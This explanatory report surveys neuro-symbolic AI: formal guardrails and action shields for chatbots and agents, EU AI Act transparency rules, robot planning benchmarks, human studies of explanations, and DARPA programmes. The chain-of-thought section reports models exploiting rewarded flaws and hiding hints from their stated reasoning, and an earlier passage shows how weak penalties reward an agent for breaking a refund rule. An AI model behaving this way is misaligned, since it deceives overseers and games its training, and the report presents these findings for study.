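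A larger policy is much harder to review. One 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. To help reviewers, the service displays rules in structured English, links each one to sentences in the source, and generates example cases that people can mark as possible or impossible. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announced tools that automate some of the repairs, but a person still has to approve each change. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* recommends starting with one section, because 10 well-tested rules are more useful than 100 untested ones. It also warns that a language model used to tidy the document first can invent rules or drop exceptions.

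Translating the conversation is a separate source of error. AWS describes a case in which "2 years" becomes `tenureMonths = 2` instead of 24. Under the leave policy, the solver would then reject a correct "yes". If the chatbot wrongly answered "no", the solver would approve the answer and cite rules to support it.

Using several models catches some of these mistakes. By default, the service reports the text as ambiguous unless all the translations agree. In the researchers' test, this reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10. But the translations can agree and still be wrong, because all the models read the same description of `tenureMonths`. If it doesn't mention months, they may all make the same mistake.

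The translation can also leave something out. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may find the statement valid. It will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated text, but the application has to check for untranslated text. Lean users also have to confirm that a formal statement means what they intended, but only once for each theorem, while a chatbot needs a new translation for every conversation.

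### Shields for systems that act

Many language models now work as agents that issue refunds or change records, and detecting a broken rule after the money has gone is of limited use. A shield checks the agent's action before it takes effect. If a shop requires a manager's approval for refunds above $500 and the agent tries to pay $800 without it, the shield can block the payment or refer it to a manager for approval.

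Someone has to write the formal specification that the shield enforces. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) proposes that a language model translate the agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for writing permissions. A program then rejects rules that are malformed, contradictory or without effect, and a second language model judges whether the rest match the original instructions. The software around the agent enforces the rules that pass both checks. Only the second language model checks the rules against the meaning of the instructions, so a mistranslation can still get through.

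The shop could instead train the agent to comply by rewarding it. Suppose the agent gains 1 point for a satisfied customer and loses 20 for each unauthorised refund that graders notice, and they notice 2% of them. An unauthorised refund that satisfies the customer then gains the agent 1 point and loses it 0.4 on average, so training encourages it to break the rule. A large enough penalty would remove that incentive but still not guarantee compliance on new inputs, whereas a shield removes the forbidden option. A shield can also do this during training, which matters when an agent learns by trial and error and some errors do real damage.

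The guarantee holds only if the shield has the right facts. It can usually get the amount of a refund from a database. But if a language model reads the manager's emails to determine whether she approved the refund, a misreading or a forged email can let an unapproved payment through. The same problem arises when a self-driving car fails to detect a pedestrian. Marra and colleagues say that such uncertainty may require probabilistic guarantees instead of absolute ones.

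The shield's model of the environment also has to be right. If the agent can issue store credit through a tool the shield does not cover, it can still give away the same $800. A permitted action can also lead to a situation where every option breaks a rule. Suppose the agent promises an $800 refund by Friday, and the shop requires it to keep its promises, but the manager is away until Monday. To prevent this, the shield would have to reject the promise, and looking that far ahead can require much more computation.

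### What an auditor would need

In a regulated industry, blocking violations may not be enough, because the company also has to show an inspector what happened. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation*, consider how drug manufacturers handle contamination and other faults. They want what they call compliance by construction, in which a formal model of the process determines which steps an agent can take at each point and the language model only carries out the step. DARPA has a related objection to adding reasoning to a finished model.

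When a fault is reported, for example, the process lets the agent classify it as minor, major or critical. A critical fault triggers a report to the regulator, which the agent cannot skip. The process can also prevent the person who investigated the fault from approving the remedy. But if the language model labels a critical contamination "minor", every later step can follow the rules without anyone notifying the regulator. Rombach and colleagues therefore keep guardrails in the design to look for errors of meaning, but accept that these cannot catch them all. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the design.

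An auditor has to examine both the rules and what the language model contributes. For the parental leave chatbot, the auditor would need roughly the following evidence.

| Point to establish | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The right rules were in force | the policy version, the handbook sentence behind each rule, and the reviewer's name |
| The verdict follows from the rules | the rules that the solver used, which another prover can recheck |
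| The translation was right | the original conversation, every model's translation, and any untranslated text |
| Translations are usually right | error rates on a sample that people translated by hand |
| The application acted on the finding | the answer that the employee received, with any earlier versions |

The service already records much of this, including numbered policy versions and the rules behind each valid finding. The auditor can recheck the solver's work exactly, but can only compare a translation with the original words and estimate how often such translations fail. The records don't show why a model turned "2 years" into 2. According to Rombach and colleagues, producing explanations that cover both the neural and the symbolic layer is one of the field's open problems.

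*VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) extends the checking to a model's chain of thought by translating each step into logic. This can expose a bad argument behind a correct answer. However, it requires more translation than checking the answer alone, and the chain of thought may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

### The transparency duty in the EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU AI Act is less specific. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as banks, not the people its decisions affect. The article doesn't require symbolic rules, a trace or a faithful explanation. The instructions for use must describe features that help explain the output only "where applicable",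 so a provider could comply with a purely neural system.

The instructions must also state the system's accuracy "including its metrics". A figure of 99% without a named metric would probably not be enough, since Automated Reasoning checks scored 99.4% for soundness, 94.4% for precision and 14.9% for recall on the same test. Providers must also explain the human oversight measures and, where relevant, how deployers can collect and interpret the system's logs.

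The duty does not apply yet. Rombach and colleagues give August 2, 2026 as the start date for high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it shortly before then, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit assessment and health insurance pricing, and from August 2, 2028 to products such as medical devices and lifts.

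A chatbot that only explains a leave policy may not count as high-risk. The mortgage assistant in AWS's launch example probably would, because it evaluates who qualifies for a loan. If a bank puts such an assistant into service before December 2027, the high-risk requirements will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date.

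## Robots that plan with symbols compared with end-to-end models

A robot has to choose a sequence of actions and move its arm accurately enough to carry out each one. A vision-language-action model (VLA) does both with one neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. A neuro-symbolic system instead uses a symbolic planner to choose the actions and smaller neural networks to control the arm. Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Is Not Right*, compared the two approaches at Tufts University, and the neuro-symbolic system performed much better.

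### Two controllers for the Tower of Hanoi

The test was a simulated Tower of Hanoi, with blocks in place of discs and three marked areas in place of rods. The robot had to move a tower one block at a time from the left area to the right, without placing a larger block on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n blocks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three blocks and 15 for four.

The VLA was π0, an open-weight model from the company Physical Intelligence. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 recorded episodes, half of them complete three-block solutions and half starting from random legal positions. One version received only the command "Play Towers of Hanoi". A second, planner-guided version received one instruction at a time, such as "Pick the red block", from a plan that was always correct and as short as possible.

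The neuro-symbolic system learned from 50 recordings of the arm picking up and placing a single block, none of which showed a complete solution. A user specifies the starting position and the goal, and a planner searches for a sequence of moves between them. An object detector then estimates the blocks' positions from two camera images, and small networks trained to imitate the recordings carry out each move.

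### Where the planner's rules come from

A planner needs a formal description of the task. People usually write it by hand in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems. The Tufts system instead learns it from the recordings, using a method that Lorang, Lu and colleagues introduced in *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025).

Each recording becomes an arrow from one arrangement of blocks to another. A person labels the arrow, here "MOVE", and compares snapshots to decide which arrangements are the same. This produces a map of the puzzle, which has 27 legal arrangements for three blocks. A solver then looks for the simplest facts and rules that would generate a map of that shape. For Hanoi it found a single rule, which allows the robot to move block x from y to z if:

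- x is on y and has nothing on top of it
- z has nothing on top of it
- z is larger than x (an area counts as larger than any block).

Lorang and colleagues supplied these words after working out what the solver's relations meant. The solver labels the relations p₁ and p₂, and writes "x has nothing on top of it" as p₁(x, x). The case for interpretability depends on concepts having names that people understand, and here they have such names only because somebody who knew the puzzle added them.

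### Success, time and energy

| | End-to-end VLA | Planner-guided VLA | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, single move | 87.0% | 59.6% | 99.0% |
| Success, three blocks | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Success, four blocks (not in training) | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Training time | 40 h 26 min | 39 h 42 min | 34 min |
| Training energy | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

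Duggan and colleagues report 50 attempts per task, although 95% and 99% can't come from exactly 50 pass-or-fail attempts. With 50 attempts, the 78% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the difference from zero.

Fine-tuning the end-to-end VLA took about 80 times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system (19 kilowatt-hours compared with 0.24). Energy per attempt understates the difference in use, because the VLA fails two times out of three. It used about 23 kJ per completed tower, compared with 0.9 kJ for the neuro-symbolic system. These figures leave out the original training of π0. Including it would widen the gap, but that training also serves many other tasks.

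### How much of the gap is planning

On three blocks, unreliable movement explains most of the VLA's failures. If each move succeeds 87% of the time, independently of the others, seven in a row succeed 0.87⁷ = 38% of the time, close to the measured 34%. The same calculation gives 93% for the neuro-symbolic system, close to the measured 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the failures to imprecise movements. The VLA often retried a missed grasp and missed again.

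Planning matters more with four blocks. A VLA that chose the right moves and succeeded at each one 87% of the time would complete about 12% of the towers. The end-to-end VLA completed none and seemed to repeat the movements it had learned for three blocks.

The planner-guided VLA also completed none, even though it had the correct plan. With four blocks, the first one belongs in the middle area, but the VLA kept carrying it to the right, where it goes in the three-block puzzle. It succeeded at this step only when it accidentally dropped the block on the way. Connecting a planner to the VLA therefore didn't help. Tufts University's publicity article *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* could suggest otherwise, because it calls the winning system a "neuro-symbolic VLA" even though that system doesn't contain a VLA.

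A stronger baseline would probably have done better. π0 dates from 2024, and the researchers kept a setting in its standard training script that applied a conversion meant for absolute positions to data that already recorded relative movements. They say turning it off didn't change the overall pattern, but give no scores. They were also surprised that the planner-guided version did so badly, because π0's developers had found that step-by-step instructions helped.

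The two systems also received different kinds of human knowledge. The VLA had to work out the rules from images, while the neuro-symbolic system was given labelled moves, a map of which arrangements lead to which, and an exact start and goal. Its designers had also divided the job into planning, detection and control. But the VLA had six times as many recordings, including complete solutions, and the knowledge from its original training.

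### Newer systems on larger and unfamiliar tasks

In *Vector-Quantized World Model*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a four-disc Tower of Hanoi, using a real robot arm. Two end-to-end models, π0.5 and Cosmos Policy, made single moves perfectly but did poorly on the full puzzle. The table gives the average share of the puzzle completed over 18 trials.

| | Trained on complete solutions | Trained on short sequences |
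|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 23% | 3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 76% | 5% |
| VQ-WM, the researchers' system | 99.6% | 100% |

These results support the Tufts finding that end-to-end models have trouble combining short skills into longer solutions. But VQ-WM has no readable symbols either. It groups camera images by how many steps the arm's controller needs to get from one image to another, learns which groups can follow which, and searches for the shortest path to the goal. The puzzle seems to require a search over distinct states, whether or not people can read them. Human knowledge still entered through the data, because a symbolic planner had generated the legal moves in the recordings.

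Further training can also make end-to-end models far more reliable. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to raise a VLA's success rate from 17.3% to 97.6% on LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks. That addresses the unreliable movements behind most of π0's failures, but doesn't establish that the model could solve a larger puzzle than those it had practised. *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) reports that the company's newer model enabled a robot to fold laundry without having seen the task before. The company describes the model's ability to recombine skills as "initial signs" of a general capability.

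Language models have caught up with classical planners. When Duggan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to plan from pictures of the puzzle, 84% of its plans were optimal and the rest were invalid, and they concluded that such models are unreliable planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested later models on 360 new tasks written in PDDL. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234. After the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini still solved 231.

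The language models still used orders of magnitude more energy than the classical planner, which ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds. A language model also can't guarantee a valid plan, so a separate program checked each one. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* cites the Tufts results as evidence that language models are an inefficient way to plan. Corrêa and colleagues' energy comparison is better evidence for that claim, because the Tufts comparison mostly measured a robot model moving blocks.

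### Who writes the description

Gemini received every task already written in PDDL, and writing those descriptions is much of the work. In *CaP-X*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe conventional robot programming as slow and the resulting programs as hard to reuse on other tasks. They had 12 language models write programs for a robot. The models succeeded less often as the researchers replaced ready-made functions with basic ones, so some of the models' apparent skill had come from whoever wrote the functions. Letting the models see the results and revise their programs recovered much of the lost success.

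Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, wrote their instructions in ordinary language. They needed six guides, totalling 1,370 lines, for three children's toys, and each guide covered one example of a task. A language model running on a single workstation then adapted the guides to other colours, sizes and shapes. It succeeded in 30 of 45 trials on a real robot arm without further programming, but took between 3.4 and 67.5 minutes.

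Language models can also write parts of the formal description. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, found that six models translated video-game testers' goals correctly more than 92% of the time. The errors came partly from ambiguous wording, as with the chatbot policies. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a vision-language model looks around a simulated home and records the relevant facts, which a symbolic planner then uses to plan the agent's actions. The system completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in one simulator and 90.3–97.8% in another.

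A model may soon be able to write the rules as well. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. However, those games proceed in turns, and a robot's surroundings are harder to divide into states and moves.

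### Wrong facts and tasks that resist description

A correct plan can still fail if the facts it relies on are wrong. If the detector confuses the small and medium blocks, the robot can break the size rule while following a plan that obeys it. A shield would have the same problem. In Lorang and colleagues' published procedure, the robot runs each skill until a learned stopping condition is met, then starts the next one without separately checking that the block is in the planned position. They say the planner can search for another plan when one fails, but neither Tufts study tested the system with hidden blocks or poor lighting.

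Other experiments suggest that performance depends heavily on perception. With the same ready-made functions, Fu and colleagues' language models did better when the simulator supplied exact positions than when they relied on cameras. When VQ-WM used too few groups of images, it merged different puzzle positions and produced plans the arm couldn't carry out. The driving model made a similar mistake when it merged pedestrians with red lights.

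Hanoi also suits a planner unusually well, since one short rule describes every legal move. Lorang and colleagues' kitchen task had only five objects, including bread, a pot and a stove, yet finding its rules took about a day of computing. A half-folded shirt would be far harder to describe, because it can crumple in so many ways that no short list of facts captures the differences that matter. Fu and colleagues list shirt folding among the tasks on which VLAs have performed impressively.

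Some researchers therefore keep the VLA for movement and use symbols only to order the steps. *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation* (Chavan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does this for handling surgical instruments, with an explicit graph of steps and branches. *NS-VLA* (2026) similarly divides an instruction into steps. After the first step, it completed 57.9% of LIBERO-Long, compared with 40.9% for general-purpose VLAs. These designs need a VLA that follows each instruction, which the planner-guided π0 often failed to do.

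### Reading and editing a plan before the robot moves

The neuro-symbolic system's plan is available before the arm moves. For three blocks, the shortest plan is:

1. small block to the right area
2. medium block to the middle area
3. small block onto the medium block
4. large block to the right area
5. small block to the left area
6. medium block onto the large block
7. small block onto the medium block.

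If the left area is wet and the small block must not touch it, an operator can delete the fact that the left area may hold the small block, and the planner has to find another route. The first four moves stay the same. The robot then puts the small block on the large one, the medium block in the left area, and the small block in the middle. Two more moves complete the tower, for a total of nine. The operator can check all nine in advance, and nobody has to retrain the robot.

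The plan doesn't show how the gripper will approach a block or whether it will drop it. A readable plan also doesn't always match what the robot does next. The planner-guided π0 received a clear instruction to put the first block in the middle but carried it to the right.

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked inside OpenVLA, a model of this kind, for signals that correspond to objects, their relations and the current action. Reading these signals could warn an operator that the model's representation of the scene is wrong. But showing that the model uses a signal for "the block is in the middle" to choose its next movement would require an intervention test.

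## Experiments on whether people understand symbolic explanations

Almost anyone can check a nine-move plan for three blocks, but most rules and traces are longer, and only experiments on people can establish whether anyone can follow and use them. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a standard for such experiments in 1988. He called a machine learner weak if its predictions improve with more data, and strong if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a person, who then does better than people who studied the same data alone.

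### Students and a fictitious chemistry problem

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) contains the first documented test of the ultra-strong standard, almost thirty years after the standard was proposed. The researchers used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples. They disguised the family relation "grandparent" as a chemistry problem so that participants could not rely on what they knew about families. Two items counted as "exothermic" if a chain of two links joined them, as two parent links join a grandparent to a grandchild.

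The participants were 43 cognitive science students who knew Prolog, a logic programming language. Twenty-two began with examples and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen of them wrote an answer, and one got it right. The 22 then took a seven-question test on new cases, saw Metagol's rules, and took a similar test. The other 21 saw the rules before their only test.

| | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
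| After seeing only examples | 1.76 |
| The same students after seeing the rules | 5.24 |
| Students who saw the rules from the start | 4.33 |

The averages leave out the student who found the rule unaided. Practice could explain some of the rise from 1.76 to 5.24, but not the 4.33 averaged by students who had taken no earlier test. Five of the seven questions were yes-or-no, so guessing would earn about 2.5 points. The 1.76 average was below that, presumably because many students had given up on some questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from students attempting more questions.

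The conditions also favoured the rules. There were only four rules, the readers had training in logic, and the facts were already symbols, so no neural network could get them wrong.

In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students short programs that defined family relations. The definition of "great-grandparent" was the longest, with eight rules in one version, yet students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on it. They averaged only 4.2 on "ancestor", which took half as many rules. "Ancestor" is recursive: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or a parent of one of Y's ancestors. Readers have to apply the definition repeatedly to its own result while keeping track of where they are. Tiredness may have lowered the "ancestor" scores, since it always came last, but the length of a definition is a poor guide to how hard it is to use.

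### When explanations made people worse

Learned rules can also harm performance, as Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) found in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*. In three earlier trials, teaching people noughts and crosses had no consistent effect, partly because most adults already played it well. So they disguised it as the Island Game, in which the nine squares became nine territories on three islands, and a player won by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

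Online participants tried to choose the best move in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then took a second test of 15 positions. During training, everyone learned which moves were correct. Some participants also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a symbolic program had learned. The rules refer to "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is still empty.

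| Position | Learned rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | make a move that wins | no gain |
| Win in two moves | make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none | better play (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | make exactly one pair, so that once your opponent has replied you can win in two | worse play (p = 0.005) |

These results come from 58 of the 90 participants, 29 with explanations and 29 without. The researchers selected people whose scores on the first test were close to average, which excluded those who already played well or had trouble with the interface. They also tried the game on university students, but only nine qualified for the analysis, too few to show a reliable effect.

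Playing better didn't mean that people could put the strategy into words. The researchers asked some participants to describe how they had chosen their moves. For two-move wins, 2 of 37 descriptions from people who had seen explanations were high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from people who had not. Nobody gave a high-quality description of a three-move win.

### The mental cost of a rule

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which has two limits. One concerns learning the rule. They model a learner as someone searching through all the rules that could be built from a few templates and terms, and they put the number of possibilities at

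mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n).

Here n is the number of clauses (single if-then statements), m the number of templates, p the number of terms, and j the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the Island Game m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each extra clause multiplies the possibilities by 4 × 2³ = 32. Judging from the written descriptions, the online participants could handle about two clauses (1,024 possibilities) and the students about four (about a million). The rule for three-move wins has seven clauses, which gives about 34 billion possibilities. People who take in only part of such a rule may play worse than if they had never seen it.

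The other limit is that a rule helps only if using it takes less effort than solving the problem without it. The researchers estimate effort by counting the symbols that a person has to process. A board counts as 10, one for each square and one for the board as a whole. Working out a single move takes 34 symbols, with 12 for the question, 21 for the boards before and after the move, and 1 for the conclusion. "Make a move that wins" saves none of this effort, because people would look for such a move anyway. Counting pairs does save effort, because the player no longer has to imagine each of the opponent's replies.

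This explanation fits the results, but the researchers estimated the limit on clauses from the same experiment the limit is meant to explain. The explanation needs testing on other tasks, with the limit fixed in advance.

If long rules overload people, teaching in stages should help. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) reports that people understood more when they learned simple concepts before complex ones. Some participants rediscovered divide-and-conquer, which solves a problem by splitting it into smaller ones.

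### Explanations written by language models

In the chemistry experiment, students read the learned rules directly. For the Island Game and the staged lessons, experts had to translate the rules into plain language. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, used language models for this translation. The task was to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a test that splits them four and four provides 1 bit of information, while one that separates a single fault from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits.

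The analysis covered 144 people. Of these, 40 learned without explanations, 62 read explanations written by language models, and 42 read short ones written by an expert. The researchers then tested them on circuits, on water pipes with a blockage, and on finding a number in an ordered list, and found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks.

The researchers did find a difference among the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In this group, those who read the expert's explanations did better on circuits than those who read the models' explanations or none. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so another study would need to confirm the result.

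Before the trial, three language models, two of which had also written explanations, graded the explanations. They rated the model-written ones above handwritten ones that had helped people learn in earlier experiments. They gave higher grades for depth and detail, but readers seem to have needed brevity. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well write better explanations, but a high grade from a language model is still no evidence that a person will learn from an explanation.

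### Correcting a model's concepts

People who use a neuro-symbolic system also have to deal with concepts that the system gets wrong. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having people correct the wrong concepts in concept bottleneck models. Earlier studies had simulated these corrections by automatically replacing wrong concepts with the right ones, which improved the models' accuracy.

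Twelve people with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten photographs of skin conditions. The model suggested whether each was malignant and listed concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". Participants could adjust a concept with a slider and watch the model's suggestion update. Seven of the twelve made a total of 93 adjustments, of which only 14 changed the suggestion. These seven diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, and the five who made no adjustments diagnosed 78.0%. The model alone got 70% right. Nobody worked without the model, so the study can't show how much the model helped.

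In a larger experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that suggested moves. Its concepts included the total of the player's cards. The table shows how often people chose the move that a strategy guide recommends.

| | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Suggested move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |

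Seeing the concepts helped, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.042 on a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement). Correcting them did not lead to a significant improvement, and only 23 of the 52 people who could make corrections did so.

The corrections often made the concepts more accurate without improving the model's answers. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model weighs the concepts differently from the people using it. The last step in their models was a small neural network, so users couldn't tell how it would respond to a correction. In DeepProbLog, by contrast, a person who corrects a digit knows that the program will add the new digit. Written rules might therefore make corrections more useful, but the experiment had no group that used them.

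Explanations can also make people too trusting. The dermatology participants who made no adjustments agreed with the model on 81.8% of the photographs, although it was right on only 70%, so they must have accepted some of its mistakes. According to *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), studies have found that rule-based explanations often persuade people to rely on an AI's predictions even when they are wrong. The review also notes that user studies often have inconsistent results.

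Adding a person to a system does not reliably improve its decisions. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* cites a meta-analysis of 370 results by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Colelough and Regli (2025) systematically reviewed 167 publications on neuro-symbolic AI from 2020 to 2024 and classed only 28% as work on explainability, compared with 63% on learning and inference and 44% on knowledge representation. A publication could count under several topics. Rombach and colleagues cite the 28% figure as a sign that researchers neglect explainability.

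The 28% therefore counts publications by topic. The category also includes trustworthiness, and a publication can belong to it without testing an explanation on anyone. The share with user tests is probably much smaller, and could exceed 28% only if some of those publications fall under other topics.

Recent work on concept-based explanations does include user studies, but many of them ask only whether people recognise a concept:

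- *ConEx* (2026) showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to find the matching explanation among five.
- *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) had 72 people name the concept that a set of images shared and pick out an image that didn't belong.
- *FaCT* (2025) collected 38 complete responses to a survey on concepts found inside an image classifier.

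Such studies can show whether a concept means anything to people, but they don't show whether seeing it helps someone catch an error, which an auditor or a doctor would need to know.

Logical explanations are harder to test because fewer people can read them. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) asked 100 people to rate explanations of what individual parts of a network detect. The explanations were logical formulas, such as combinations of "and", "or" and "not". The paper lists the formulas' complexity as a limitation, partly because it limits who can take part in a study.

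*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that Michie's ultra-strong standard should become a central goal for AI systems that do research, and that different scientists may need different explanations of the same discovery. If so, one test on students can't establish whether an explanation is comprehensible.

### Testing whether a chain of thought is faithful

A language model's chain of thought is an alternative to a symbolic explanation. It is written in ordinary language, requires no training in logic to read, and can deal with almost any subject. However, the model may have reached its answer in a different way from the one the chain of thought describes.

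Researchers can test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask it again with a note in the question's metadata that gives the answer as C. If the model switches to C, the note probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the note. If 40 out of 100 answers switch and 10 of those 40 chains of thought mention the note, the faithfulness score is 10/40, or 25%. The researchers also have to allow for answers that would have changed by chance.

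Anthropic researchers ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most tasks their chains of thought mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

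Yang also cites *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, in which Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planting hints. They asked pairs of questions such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?". A model that consistently answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, is probably justifying an answer it was already inclined to give. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of the pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%.

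The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible because they measure different things. The 0.04% is a share of all the question pairs, most of which included nothing likely to be left out of an explanation. The 25% is a share of only the cases where something had influenced the answer. Users can judge from the first kind of figure how often explanations go wrong in ordinary use, but an auditor who suspects a hidden influence needs the second.

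All of these models are old, and the percentages may not apply to current ones. The type of task probably matters as well. A model can copy an answer from a hint without writing out any steps, but it may need written steps to complete a long calculation. In that case, the steps are more likely to reflect how it reached the answer.

### Readable explanations and faithful ones

A symbolic trace would pass the hint test for the solver's step, because a solver can use only the facts and rules it receives. The neural network that supplies those facts has no such restriction. If someone sticks a label reading "battery" on a glass jar at the recycling plant, the network may read the label and report a battery, sending the jar to the locked bin. Every step of the trace is faithful, but none mentions the label. The car that stops for a pedestrian and reports a red light has the same gap in its explanation.

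Marra and colleagues suggest studying the neural step separately, for instance by identifying the circuits in the network that produce a symbol. A user who wants a full explanation then needs two methods, and only the symbolic one is faithful by construction.

| | Symbolic trace | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the computation | yes, for the symbolic step | not reliably |
| Covers the neural network's part | no | appears to, but may leave out what mattered |
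| Easy to read | only if short and simple to apply | usually |

A faithful trace can lose its advantage if it is too long, as with the 17 million lines of Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI* also describes a 2018 study of 100 people, in which longer explanations and repeated variables slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. One DARPA programme sets a numerical limit on the size of explanations. The results for "ancestor" and the Island Game suggest that such a limit should also account for how much work each rule takes to apply.

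A language model could instead summarise a long trace, but its summary might be wrong. In the 2025 circuit study, several explanations rated highly by the model judges ignored the structure of the circuit, which would have taught people the wrong strategy. The researchers caught the mistake by comparing the explanations with the learned program. They could not have made this comparison with a chain of thought, because there would have been no such program.

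## DARPA's ANSR and CLARA programmes

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has two programmes that pay teams to combine neural networks with logic. Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) dates from 2022. CLARA, which sets a numerical limit on the size of explanations, opened to proposals in February 2026. Both programmes set targets before the work began, so they test the technical claims as well as fund the work.

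### The three waves

John Launchbury, a former director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, set out three waves of AI in 2017. The first was handwritten rules and the second was statistical learning. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) describes the third as autonomy that can reason through unfamiliar problems during a mission. In Launchbury's scheme, each wave makes the machine a more capable partner. The idea of machines as partners is an old one at DARPA. J.C.R. Licklider, who headed one of its offices, wrote about "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960.

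Launchbury defined the third wave by what a machine can do, not by how it is built. People who present neuro-symbolic AI as the third wave add a claim about method, which is less secure than it was in 2017 because language models, which belong to the second wave, now solve mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. That is at least part of what Launchbury reserved for the third wave.

DARPA committed $2 billion in 2018 to AI Next, a campaign whose aims included common-sense reasoning. ANSR is a much smaller programme, but it specifies the method to be used.

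### ANSR's hypothesis

DARPA's 2022 call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)*, attributes several weaknesses of machine learning to neural networks' inability to take in background knowledge and their treatment of observations as unrelated, although a common cause often links them. DARPA hypothesises that hybrid algorithms, which acquire symbolic knowledge and reason with it at scale, will cope with disturbances, generalise to new situations and provide evidence for trusting them.

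For example, suppose a drone films a lorry going behind a building and then a lorry coming out on the other side. A network that classifies each frame separately does not link the two sightings. A program with a street map and a rule about how fast lorries travel can infer that they are probably of the same vehicle.

DARPA sketched one way to build such a system. The network adjusts its weights to fit the data. A separate procedure then searches for a combination of known building blocks, such as equations of motion or short programs, that reproduces the same data. The result feeds into the network's training, and the cycle repeats until the symbolic description stops changing. When the system is in use, the network and the symbolic description again adjust to each other until they give the same answer. DARPA called the design notional and invited others.

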